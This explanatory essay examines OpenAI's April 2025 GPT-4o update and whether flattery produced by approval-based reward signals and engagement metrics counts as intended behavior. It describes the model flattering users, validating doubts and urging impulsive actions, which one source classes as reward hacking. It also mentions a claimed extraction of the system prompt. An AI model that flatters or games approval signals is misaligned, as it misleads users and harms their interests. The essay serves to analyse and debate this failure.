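# Whether foreseeable side effects of chosen product metrics count as intended model behavior

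## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and three senses of "intended"

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within a week because the model flattered people and agreed with almost anything they wrote. This is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or of their interests. OpenAI described the behavior as unintended. Critics replied that the company had chosen to measure and reward what users liked, and that a flattering model was the predictable result.

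The disagreement matters beyond one update. Companies that run chatbots judge them by chosen numbers, called product metrics, such as daily active users or the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. If the model then acquires a harmful habit that nobody wrote down as a goal, did the company intend the habit? If not, what responsibility does it still bear?

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two postmortems. In its release notes, OpenAI presented the update as modest. It said the model would be better at deciding when to save memories and at solving scientific and mathematical problems, and would be "more proactive" in conversation.

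Users complained immediately. On Friday 25 April, one wrote on X that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said he would fix it (The Star, *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why*, 2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI removed the update for free users first, then for paying users (Gerken, BBC, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

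Much of the flattery was comic. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another claimed to have steered a runaway trolley away from a toaster and into several animals, and reported that ChatGPT praised them for prioritizing "what mattered most to you in the moment". The journalist Sharon Goldman describes a milder case in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025). She writes that the model called her outline "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer", which she enjoyed until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI conceded that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company connected with risks to mental health and with emotional over-reliance.

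ChatGPT already tended to flatter users before the April update. Two days before the rollout, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) described complaints about an update of 27 March. Altman's apology, reproduced in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), covered "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". On 28 April, OpenAI restored the version from March.

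### How OpenAI builds and reviews an update

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. To make such an update, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into a single model. They start from a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. They first train it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the training procedure makes highly scored kinds of response more likely.

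Reward signals that reflect human taste usually come from comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a technical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the RLHF of its title), sets out the standard arrangement. Human labelers pick the better of two responses, many times over. Developers then fit a reward function r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, so that the responses people preferred tend to get the higher numbers. Training looks for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

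average of r(x, y) − β × (distance of π from the starting model)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it began, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The expression includes what the developers hoped for only to the extent that r happens to capture it.

OpenAI lists several reward signals that it uses together: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users. It says the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behavior. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for being liked, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for three quarters of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by the same margin, though nobody has written an instruction to flatter. OpenAI attributes the April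 2025 problem to a shift in the balance of its signals.

OpenAI then reviews the finished candidate. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations can block a launch, though in 2025 they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talk with the model at length and judge how it feels to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

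For the April update, engineers produced many candidate versions of the model and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI launched HH even though some of its expert testers had doubts.

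### Three places where a metric can enter

A product metric can directly shape a model when it is used as a reward signal in training. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers also showed users millions of paired answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences.

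A metric can also decide which candidate model ships. This is a form of optimization even though it doesn't change any of the candidates. Engineers sometimes have a model write N answers to one prompt and keep only the answer with the highest reward. The larger N is, the more strongly this selects for whatever the reward favors. A company that tries several models on its users and ships the top scorer is selecting among models in a similar way, though the effect is much weaker with only a handful of candidates. Fortune quoted one observer's guess about OpenAI's trials: "More flattering answers probably win a side-by-side."

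Finally, a metric used as a business target works through people, by determining what teams spend their time on and what managers count as success. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, and his colleagues began to track how many people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some researchers at the company could not see why it mattered. By April 2025 the daily and weekly return rates had become important measures. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but confirms that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. In October 2025 an internal memo set the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

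A company can choose any one of these uses without the others. It could train on thumbs ratings without basing a sales goal on them, or try to increase daily users while training its model only for accuracy. In April 2025, thumbs ratings were part of both training and the A/B tests, while daily return appeared in the A/B results and served as a business metric. Neither OpenAI's postmortems nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe daily return as a reward signal.

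People in this dispute often confuse these uses. The Decoder sums up the New York Times investigation as evidence that OpenAI "systematically optimized ChatGPT for maximum user retention", which many readers will take to mean that the company trained the model on retention, but the investigation describes an evaluation metric and a launch decision. OpenAI's disavowal of time spent concerns how the company defines success and leaves open what the A/B tests counted under "usage patterns". The word "engagement" adds to the confusion because it covers time spent, daily return and clicks, and a company may pursue one of them and ignore the rest.

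### Specified, selected and aimed-at behavior

"Intended model behavior" is also ambiguous. In one sense it means specified behavior, which is what the developer's written rules require of the model. OpenAI publishes its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025). The version dated 11 April describes itself as an outline of "the intended behavior" of the company's models, and it contains a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". According to that section, the assistant exists to help users, not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one worked example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the 5-7-5 pattern, and OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that praises the poem without mentioning the broken pattern. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had this section in mind when he told Goldman that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals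 than they want for it".

The rule on sycophancy is a default that a user may explicitly override, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models in production did not yet fully reflect the rules. OpenAI also ranks system messages above this rule. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt that accompanied the April update, and his version includes the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." If the extract is genuine, one of OpenAI's own written instructions was to mirror the user, although matching someone's tone is much less than endorsing their ideas. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, as writing that the original system message "had unintended behavior effects".

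Behavior is selected if training or testing favored it because it raised a score, whether or not anyone wanted it. For example, heavy use of antibiotics selects for resistant bacteria, though no doctor wants them. The evidence that OpenAI's process selected for sycophancy is fairly good but not conclusive. The company acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and HH, the candidate that won the A/B test, was sycophantic. But HH also differed from its rivals in other ways, and users may have liked it for those.

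Behavior is aimed-at when the people in charge had it as a goal or chose it as a means to a goal. The rules and scores alone cannot establish this. Two managers might both want users to return daily and both approve the same model. One believes people come back because the answers are useful, while the other believes they come back because the model flatters them, and approves it for that reason. Only the second manager aimed at flattery, even though the metric, the model and the harm are the same in both cases.

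In April 2025, OpenAI's published rules forbade sycophancy, but its training and testing probably favored it. The two sides dispute whether anyone aimed at it. OpenAI wrote that the model had behaved "in ways that were not intended". This is accurate in the sense that the behavior violated the Model Spec, but as a claim about the company's aims, it is OpenAI's testimony about itself, and one has to weigh it against other evidence.

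### The terms of the dispute

A side effect is a result of an action that is neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. An effect is foreseen if someone expected it, and foreseeable if a careful person in that position would have expected it. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk.

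A side effect can be foreseen. Doctors know that antibiotics breed resistance and prescribe them anyway, often with good reason. So when OpenAI wrote in its first postmortem that desirable qualities such as supportiveness "can have unintended side effects", it left open whether anyone at the company had expected this one.

There are three competing views of the April update. OpenAI holds that the behavior was an accident, because training produced something the company had forbidden and did not want, and the company removed it within days of release. Some critics hold that OpenAI chose the behavior when it chose the metric. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reports the technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz's charge that OpenAI is "optimizing for engagement", and on this view a company that keeps rewarding approval cannot disown the flattery that results. Others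 think that blame does not depend on intent, and that it is enough that a careful company would have seen the risk and guarded against it.

The issue has since come up in official investigations. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena. The records they demanded included some on sycophancy and some on user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

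## The case that the behavior was an accident

OpenAI published the first of its two postmortems late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and the longer one on 2 May. In a third post, on 4 August, the company set out what it wants ChatGPT to achieve. Taken together, the posts support the following argument:

1. OpenAI's published rules told the model not to flatter users.
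2. The changes in the update looked beneficial one at a time, and the model became sycophantic only when engineers combined them.
3. OpenAI's tests before launch gave good results, and none of them measured sycophancy.
4. Once the company saw how the model behaved, it withdrew the update within days.
5. OpenAI's goal is for people to find ChatGPT useful, and it does not try to maximize the time they spend there.
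6. Therefore nobody in charge had flattery as a goal, or as a means to one.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because all five premises could be true of a company in which one senior manager quietly wanted a more flattering model. The argument works better as a claim about the best explanation, because one would expect these facts if the behavior was an accident, and some would be surprising if somebody had wanted it.

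### The rule against sycophancy

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the Model Spec then in force that sycophancy "erodes trust". It said the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The assistant's factual answers should not change with how a user phrases the question, and it should not tell white lies to make people feel better. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. OpenAI marks the reply that she surely will if the user is truly sorry as a violation. The company later described the April model's answers in much the same terms, as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

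In February 2025, when OpenAI greatly expanded the Model Spec, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported in its headline that the company wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. OpenAI had therefore disowned the behavior more than two months before the update, and before the public complained about it.

A published rule is still limited evidence of what a company wants. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the rules to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It also concedes that training can "inadvertently teach" behavior that breaks the rules, and says it treats such cases as "a serious bug". But OpenAI can fix the bug by changing either the model's behavior or the Model Spec. The Model Spec therefore records what the company endorsed on a given date. It is good evidence that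 flattery was not official policy in April 2025, but weaker evidence of what a particular team wanted from a particular update.

### How harmless changes could add up

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In its longer post, OpenAI wrote that these changes had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One of them was the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In its shorter post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT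 changes over time.

A reward signal can lose influence even if no one lowers its weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal has a weight of 3 and all the others have a combined weight of 1, so the primary signal makes up 75% of the total. If engineers add new signals with a combined weight of 2, the primary signal's weight of 3 makes up only 50%.

Several changes could also each pass a test alone but fail together. Suppose that an honest answer normally beats a flattering one by 3 points, and that each of three changes moves the balance 1.2 points toward flattery. The honest answer still wins by 1.8 points after any one change and by 0.6 after any two, but after all three it loses by 0.6 and the model learns to flatter. An engineer who tested each change separately and looked only at which answer won would have seen nothing wrong.

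OpenAI's other tests did not catch the problem either. Its offline evaluations, including those that tested behavior, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the company had not yet made its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance part of its launch process. According to OpenAI, the experts who tried the model by hand did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried more about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The Decoder, however, drawing on press accounts, writes that an internal team did warn of sycophancy.

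According to OpenAI, the people who approved the launch had good scores and knew that some colleagues felt vaguely uneasy. They also expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which the company says is why it didn't announce it.

### The argument from the quick withdrawal

If OpenAI had wanted a flattering model because flattery brings people back, its decision to withdraw the model would be hard to explain. Users in the A/B test had liked the model and returned to it more often, and by 25 April OpenAI had released it to everyone. Two days later the company changed the model's instructions to tone it down, and the day after that it began to remove the model.

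The argument is strong against the charge that OpenAI wanted the behavior users saw that weekend, but weaker against the charge that it wanted a somewhat more agreeable model and got a far more agreeable one than it intended. A company with that aim would also have withdrawn the update, since the flattery had become a public joke by Sunday. OpenAI says it spent the two days after the release monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but that doesn't show what it would have done if nobody had complained.

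OpenAI's later decision to bring back GPT-4o complicates the case that the behavior was an accident. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after many users protested. Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, quotes OpenAI's later explanation that some users "preferred GPT‑4o’s conversational style and warmth". When it restored GPT-4o, OpenAI already had a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety, gives scores on this test of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better.

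The GPT-4o that returned in August was not the withdrawn April version, and the people who used it had asked for it. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Even so, OpenAI knowingly supplied a model that had scored as more sycophantic than the alternative on the company's own test, because some customers liked it better. The April withdrawal is good evidence that the company would not accept flattery that strong, but not that it would refuse milder flattery that users enjoyed.

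### Daily return as a sign of usefulness

OpenAI's account also depends on what the company was trying to achieve. In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It does track how regularly people return, which it takes as a sign that they find the product useful.

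There is a sensible case for choosing return rate over time spent as a metric, since users may spend longer with a product when it fails them. If someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and it works, she might leave after a minute and come back the next week with another question. If it fails, she may spend twenty minutes rephrasing her request and then try a competitor.

A return rate also has an advantage over thumbs ratings, because the user can click thumbs-up before she has tried the formula but decides whether to come back after she has tried it. If OpenAI's mistake in April was to put too much weight on short-term feedback, the return rate is a reasonable place to look for a correction. OpenAI adds a commercial reason, which is that people whom ChatGPT really helps will "subscribe for the long haul". A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much time she spends using ChatGPT.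 A restaurant owner who counts her regulars is usually trying to find out whether the food is good, and a manager who tracks daily return may be doing the same for a product.

But daily return rate measures usefulness only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. A user can see whether a formula works, but someone who asks whether his business plan is promising, or whether he is right to be angry with his brother, may never find out if the answer was good, and he may well go back to the adviser who made him feel better. OpenAI wrote in May that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, so the measure had become less reliable. In the April A/B test, the sycophantic candidate did better on daily return, so the measure did not expose the problem. This does not make the choice of measure dishonest, because a manager can sincerely but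 wrongly take return rate as a sign of usefulness.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) repeats the company's earlier claim about time spent: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A section of the October 2025 Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. In March 2026, OpenAI described that section as a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

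These statements concern revenue and time spent, so a company could keep to all of them while choosing models by how often people return. Someone must also decide which time is "non-beneficial". The commercial argument from August has weakened because OpenAI announced in the January post that it would test advertisements for users of its free and cheapest plans. Subscribers pay the same fee however often they visit, but advertising revenue usually rises with more frequent visits.

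### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Failures look more predictable once they have happened. Anyone who reads after April 2025 that testers felt the model was "slightly off" knows that this remark turned out to matter. The people who decided on the launch had to judge it among all the remarks that testers make about other updates.

A warning can seem much clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious personality flaw, and that testers feel vaguely uneasy about 40 of those 50 but also about 285 of the 950 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 40 in 325 chance, or about 12%, of being flawed. A manager who had heard about the unease would still have been right to think that the update was probably fine. But a 12% chance of a serious flaw might justify another week of tests, particularly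 for a product with so many users. The hindsight argument is therefore a better answer to the charge that OpenAI knew what would happen than to the charge that it should have checked.

The risk could be seen before the update, so hindsight isn't the only reason it looks foreseeable. OpenAI had already written its rule against sycophancy, and in its May post it acknowledged that it had "had discussions about risks related to sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while".

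OpenAI has sometimes used words that suggest the behavior was less predictable. The GPT-5 system card refers to sycophantic behaviors "that emerged in our GPT-4o model". "Emergent" often describes something that a whole system does but no single part does, such as a traffic jam. Traffic engineers predict jams every day, so emergence in this sense doesn't excuse a company by itself. It would be an excuse only if nobody could have predicted the behavior from what people knew beforehand. A failure to predict it isn't enough, because people may not have looked.

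*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a good example of an effect that was very hard to predict. It explains why several of OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the company released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators later found that "Nerdy", a personality users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They then compared answers from training that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI had "unknowingly" rewarded the habit, which then spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality.

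Few people who set out to reward a playful style would have thought to count mentions of goblins, and fewer still would have expected them to turn up elsewhere. The sycophancy of April 2025 was easier to foresee. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback sometimes rewards agreement, which is unsurprising. Georgetown Law classes the episode as reward hacking, a known failure in which a model exploits feedback to win superficial approval. OpenAI also had a rule against the behavior, with examples of good and bad answers that could have been the start of a test.

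OpenAI's later work shows that such a test was feasible. For GPT-5, developers scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The company published these results in August 2025, just over three months after it withdrew the April update.

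Combining several changes does not make the result unpredictable. In the invented example above, the honest answer's lead fell from 3 points to 1.8 after a single change. An engineer who had measured the lead, and not just which answer won, could have added up the three effects and predicted the problem. Real changes may interact in less orderly ways, and OpenAI may have had no good way to tell how strong the flattery would be or which combination would cause it. But the May post mostly describes a known kind of risk that nobody at the company measured. OpenAI says there that it "can't predict every issue", which is true, but it explains this one by saying that its evaluations "weren’t broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy.

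The accident view can be right even if the side effects were foreseeable. People can fail to predict something they could have predicted, and in that case they did not aim at it.

### What OpenAI concedes and what it leaves out

OpenAI does not claim that the launch itself was an accident. In the May post, it describes deciding whether to hold back the update because of the testers' doubts, despite good evaluations and A/B results. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It calls this "the wrong call" and accepts that "it’s ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". On this account, people knowingly chose the evaluations and A/B results over the testers' doubts, and the accident was what they failed to see when they did so. Georgetown Law writes, more harshly, that OpenAI went ahead "despite recognized issues". By OpenAI's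 account, its staff recognized a general risk of sycophancy before the launch and felt a vague unease about this model, but nobody had connected the two.

The software developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a limit, since engineers write postmortems to find out which safeguard failed and how to repair it, and seldom ask what the people involved were hoping for. OpenAI's posts contain little about what its staff were hoping for beyond the statement that the behavior was unintended.

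The posts also lack the figures an outsider would need to check the explanation. OpenAI does not give the weights of its reward signals before and after the update, or estimate how much each change contributed. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and qualifies it with "may have" and "likely". It does not report how often users of the new model returned, how many people took part in the A/B test or how long the test ran. It does not name the people who made the decision or say what else they considered. In the goblin case, OpenAI published an audit of the responsible reward signal. It could in principle use the same method to compare sycophantic answers with honest ones and show which signals favored flattery and by how much.

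The two posts also differ on the thumbs ratings. The first lists them among the signals OpenAI ordinarily uses to teach its models. The second says they were the basis of an "additional reward signal" that came with the April update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Both descriptions may be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other form. But the difference affects how much the company could have foreseen. If it had long trained its models on these ratings, it had time to learn that they favor agreeable answers. The effects of a new signal would have been harder to judge, which gave the company more reason to test for them.

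Some of the missing figures may come out in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. California's attorney general sued the following month and alleged that the company had made deceptive claims about safety, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). If these cases reach discovery, the states could ask for the signal weights and the A/B test results.

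## The case that choosing the metric was choosing the behavior

OpenAI has acknowledged that it rewarded answers users liked, and that it launched the April update because users liked the new model. Its critics argue that anyone who rewards a metric while knowing what behavior raises it has chosen that behavior. On this view, OpenAI chose flattery even if nobody there asked for it, and the critics do not think they need to see its signal weights to know that.

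### The engagement critique

Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks". Jim Steyer, head of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, blames "years of prioritizing engagement" on social media for a mental health crisis, and asks whether AI companies will learn from it. Families suing OpenAI allege that it put engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o.

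These claims differ in strength. A company can run the risk Krueger describes without wanting any harm to follow, and it can have bad priorities, as the families allege, without having chosen flattery in particular. To get from the metric to a choice of flattery, a critic needs something like this argument:

1. OpenAI rewarded user approval in training, and it decided which model to launch partly by approval and daily return.
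2. Flattery raises approval, and perhaps daily return as well.
3. OpenAI knew this.
4. Someone who rewards a number, knowing what raises it, chooses whatever raises it.
5. Therefore OpenAI chose flattery.

### What OpenAI measured and rewarded

OpenAI cared enough about its usage figures to hire an audience measurement company in early 2023 and later buy it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI withdrew the April update, its teams reviewed what had gone into it and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI's May post describes several changes that were harmless individually but together caused the problem. The first, simpler explanation suits the critics better because it puts the fault in the reward for approval.

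Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Wall Street Journal, December 2025) describes an older and larger use of approval. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same request and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of these choices, an approach known inside the company as LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". A person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that the company trained a language model to have the same preferences as its users, and then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This preference model is the reward function r(x, y) described earlier, with ChatGPT's own users in place of hired labelers.

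A model that maximizes such a score can end up far more flattering than its users prefer. Suppose users pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. That preference is slight, but it gives the flattering answer the higher score, and the harder the company optimizes for the score, the closer the model comes to flattering every time.

The Journal's account of how OpenAI developed GPT-4o before its May 2024 release also supports the critics' case. Versions trained heavily on user choices showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one, and it did far better than the company had expected. Training on preferences had apparently made the model more popular without making it much more capable. People may still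 have had good reasons to like it, since a clear answer can be better than a muddled one of equal accuracy, and a science test would not measure that difference.

OpenAI also tracked how many daily users GPT-4o added to ChatGPT. Employees could see the count on internal dashboards, and the company promoted it in town-hall meetings and on Slack. Relying on user feedback raised the number considerably. One person who worked on the model described the rise as "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, though some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

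Even on this account, OpenAI trained the model on choices between answers, not on daily active users, and saw the number of daily users rise. That is enough for the critics' case if the people who saw the rise understood its cause. But the "wow" remark comes without a figure, a date or a comparison group, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the rise came from flattery and how much from a model that was more pleasant in other ways.

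OpenAI still wanted more users. It aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed the target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which repeats a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

Much of the reporting on GPT-4o's training also relies on unnamed sources. Four unnamed employees told the Times about the April candidate's A/B results. The accounts of LUPO and of GPT-4o's success on LM Arena come from unnamed people who worked on the model or its training, and only one of them described the "wow" bump. Turley, however, spoke on the record about tracking usage. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs ratings in training, compared preferences and usage patterns in A/B tests, and tracks how often people return. These facts support most of the critics' first premise, but the critics need the unnamed sources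 to show how heavily OpenAI relied on approval and how much it gained from doing so.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help people "thrive and reach their goals", and gave its usual reason for tracking whether they return. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and so concedes that it aims for engagement, on the condition that it is healthy. OpenAI needs a second measure to enforce that condition, because a count of returning users doesn't distinguish healthy habits from unhealthy ones. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

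An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company can make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable because "we carefully balance user feedback with expert review", safety systems and extensive testing. OpenAI also says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. If that is right, the company does not simply accept whatever raises approval, because expert opinion and other signals can count against it. In deciding on the April 2025 launch, however, OpenAI put the A/B results ahead of the experts' doubts, so the reply better describes how OpenAI says it works now than how it made that decision.

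According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on user preferences since before its release, and this was a large part of why people liked it. OpenAI's May post called the thumbs ratings an "additional reward signal". That signal may have been new in April even if training on approval was not, because a thumbs rating judges one answer, while LUPO used choices between two.

OpenAI does not say in that post how much the older preference data counted, or whether it was part of the "primary reward signal" that had held sycophancy in check. If it counted for a lot, the company had about a year before the April update to observe its effects.

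### From the number to whatever moves it

Even if OpenAI relied on approval as heavily as the Journal's sources say, the critics' fourth premise needs a defense. Suppose a call center manager pays agents a bonus for every call they finish. Some agents learn to solve problems faster, and others hang up on difficult callers. If the manager didn't expect anyone to hang up, few people would say he chose that behavior. If he reads the complaints every month and keeps the same bonus, it is much harder for him to deny that he chose it. The premise is plausible only because it includes the words "knowing what raises it".

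Such knowledge can be more or less specific. The manager may know that bonuses tempt people to cut corners without knowing that his own agents hang up on callers. Similarly, people at OpenAI may have known that user feedback tends to favor agreement without knowing that this model had started flattering users. If they had only the general knowledge, they took a risk. A critic who says they chose the flattery has to show that they knew something closer to the actual result.

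OpenAI might object that rewarding approval is not the same as choosing flattery, because many things raise approval, including correct answers. The critics can reply that OpenAI treats a high return rate as a sign of usefulness. If the company takes credit for the good behavior its metrics reward, it cannot disown the bad behavior they reward merely because nobody explicitly asked for it. However, OpenAI had written down that it wanted helpful answers and did not want flattery. How much that rule matters depends on what the company did when the rule and the metric conflicted.

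### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The well-known slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID, is a broader claim than the critics' and has no condition about knowledge. It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In an address published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he called the slogan "bald fact" and a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention".

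The slogan has become popular among people who build software. In *Systems*, Anil Dash (2024) concludes from it that "the machine is never broken" and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. Applied to ChatGPT, this would settle the dispute, because the system flattered people in April 2025 and flattering them would therefore have been its purpose.

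Beer meant something more modest by "purpose", namely an observer's description of how a system behaves. Jose (2022), in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...*, quotes him as writing that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer once complained that a carmaker's slow method of moving spare parts between garages was, for a customer like him, a system for not supplying spare parts, but he did not think the carmaker wanted its customers to go without. OpenAI could likewise accept that ChatGPT's purpose, in this sense, was to flatter users and still deny that anyone there wanted it to.

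The blogger nelhage (2025) traces much of the quarrel over the slogan to people confusing two uses of it. Engineers often use it as advice to study what a system actually does and ignore what its makers say it is for. In political arguments, people use it to infer a motive, reasoning that if a system keeps causing harm, its operators may want the harm, whatever they claim. nelhage considers the engineers' advice close to a truism and the inference about motives a useful rule of thumb that must be weighed against other evidence. The first use is enough to show that OpenAI's process selected for sycophancy, but a critic who says that OpenAI wanted the sycophancy is inferring a motive.

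The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in April 2025 in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, though he was not writing about AI. His examples are ordinary institutions. A cancer hospital cures about two thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. The purpose of New York's buses is to carry people, and the billions of pounds of carbon dioxide they emit are an unintended side effect. If every result were a purpose, he points out, no system could ever fail and no consequence could be unintended.

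Some readers replied that if an organization knows about a side effect and continues anyway, the side effect has become part of its purpose. Alexander, in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, answers that this makes the word "purpose" meaningless. He imagines a government department whose purpose is to emit carbon dioxide, and whose pipes people sometimes ride motorcycles on. This department and a bus system both emit gas and move people, but they are plainly different, and the natural way to state the difference is to say what each is for.

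He adds that a claim about purpose should predict behavior. A hospital would adopt a cheap policy that raised its cure rate, and if the rate rose to 70%, it would not try to lower it again. By this standard, flattery was not OpenAI's ultimate goal, because the company would surely have welcomed a model that brought back as many people without flattering them and rejected one that flattered people but drove them away.

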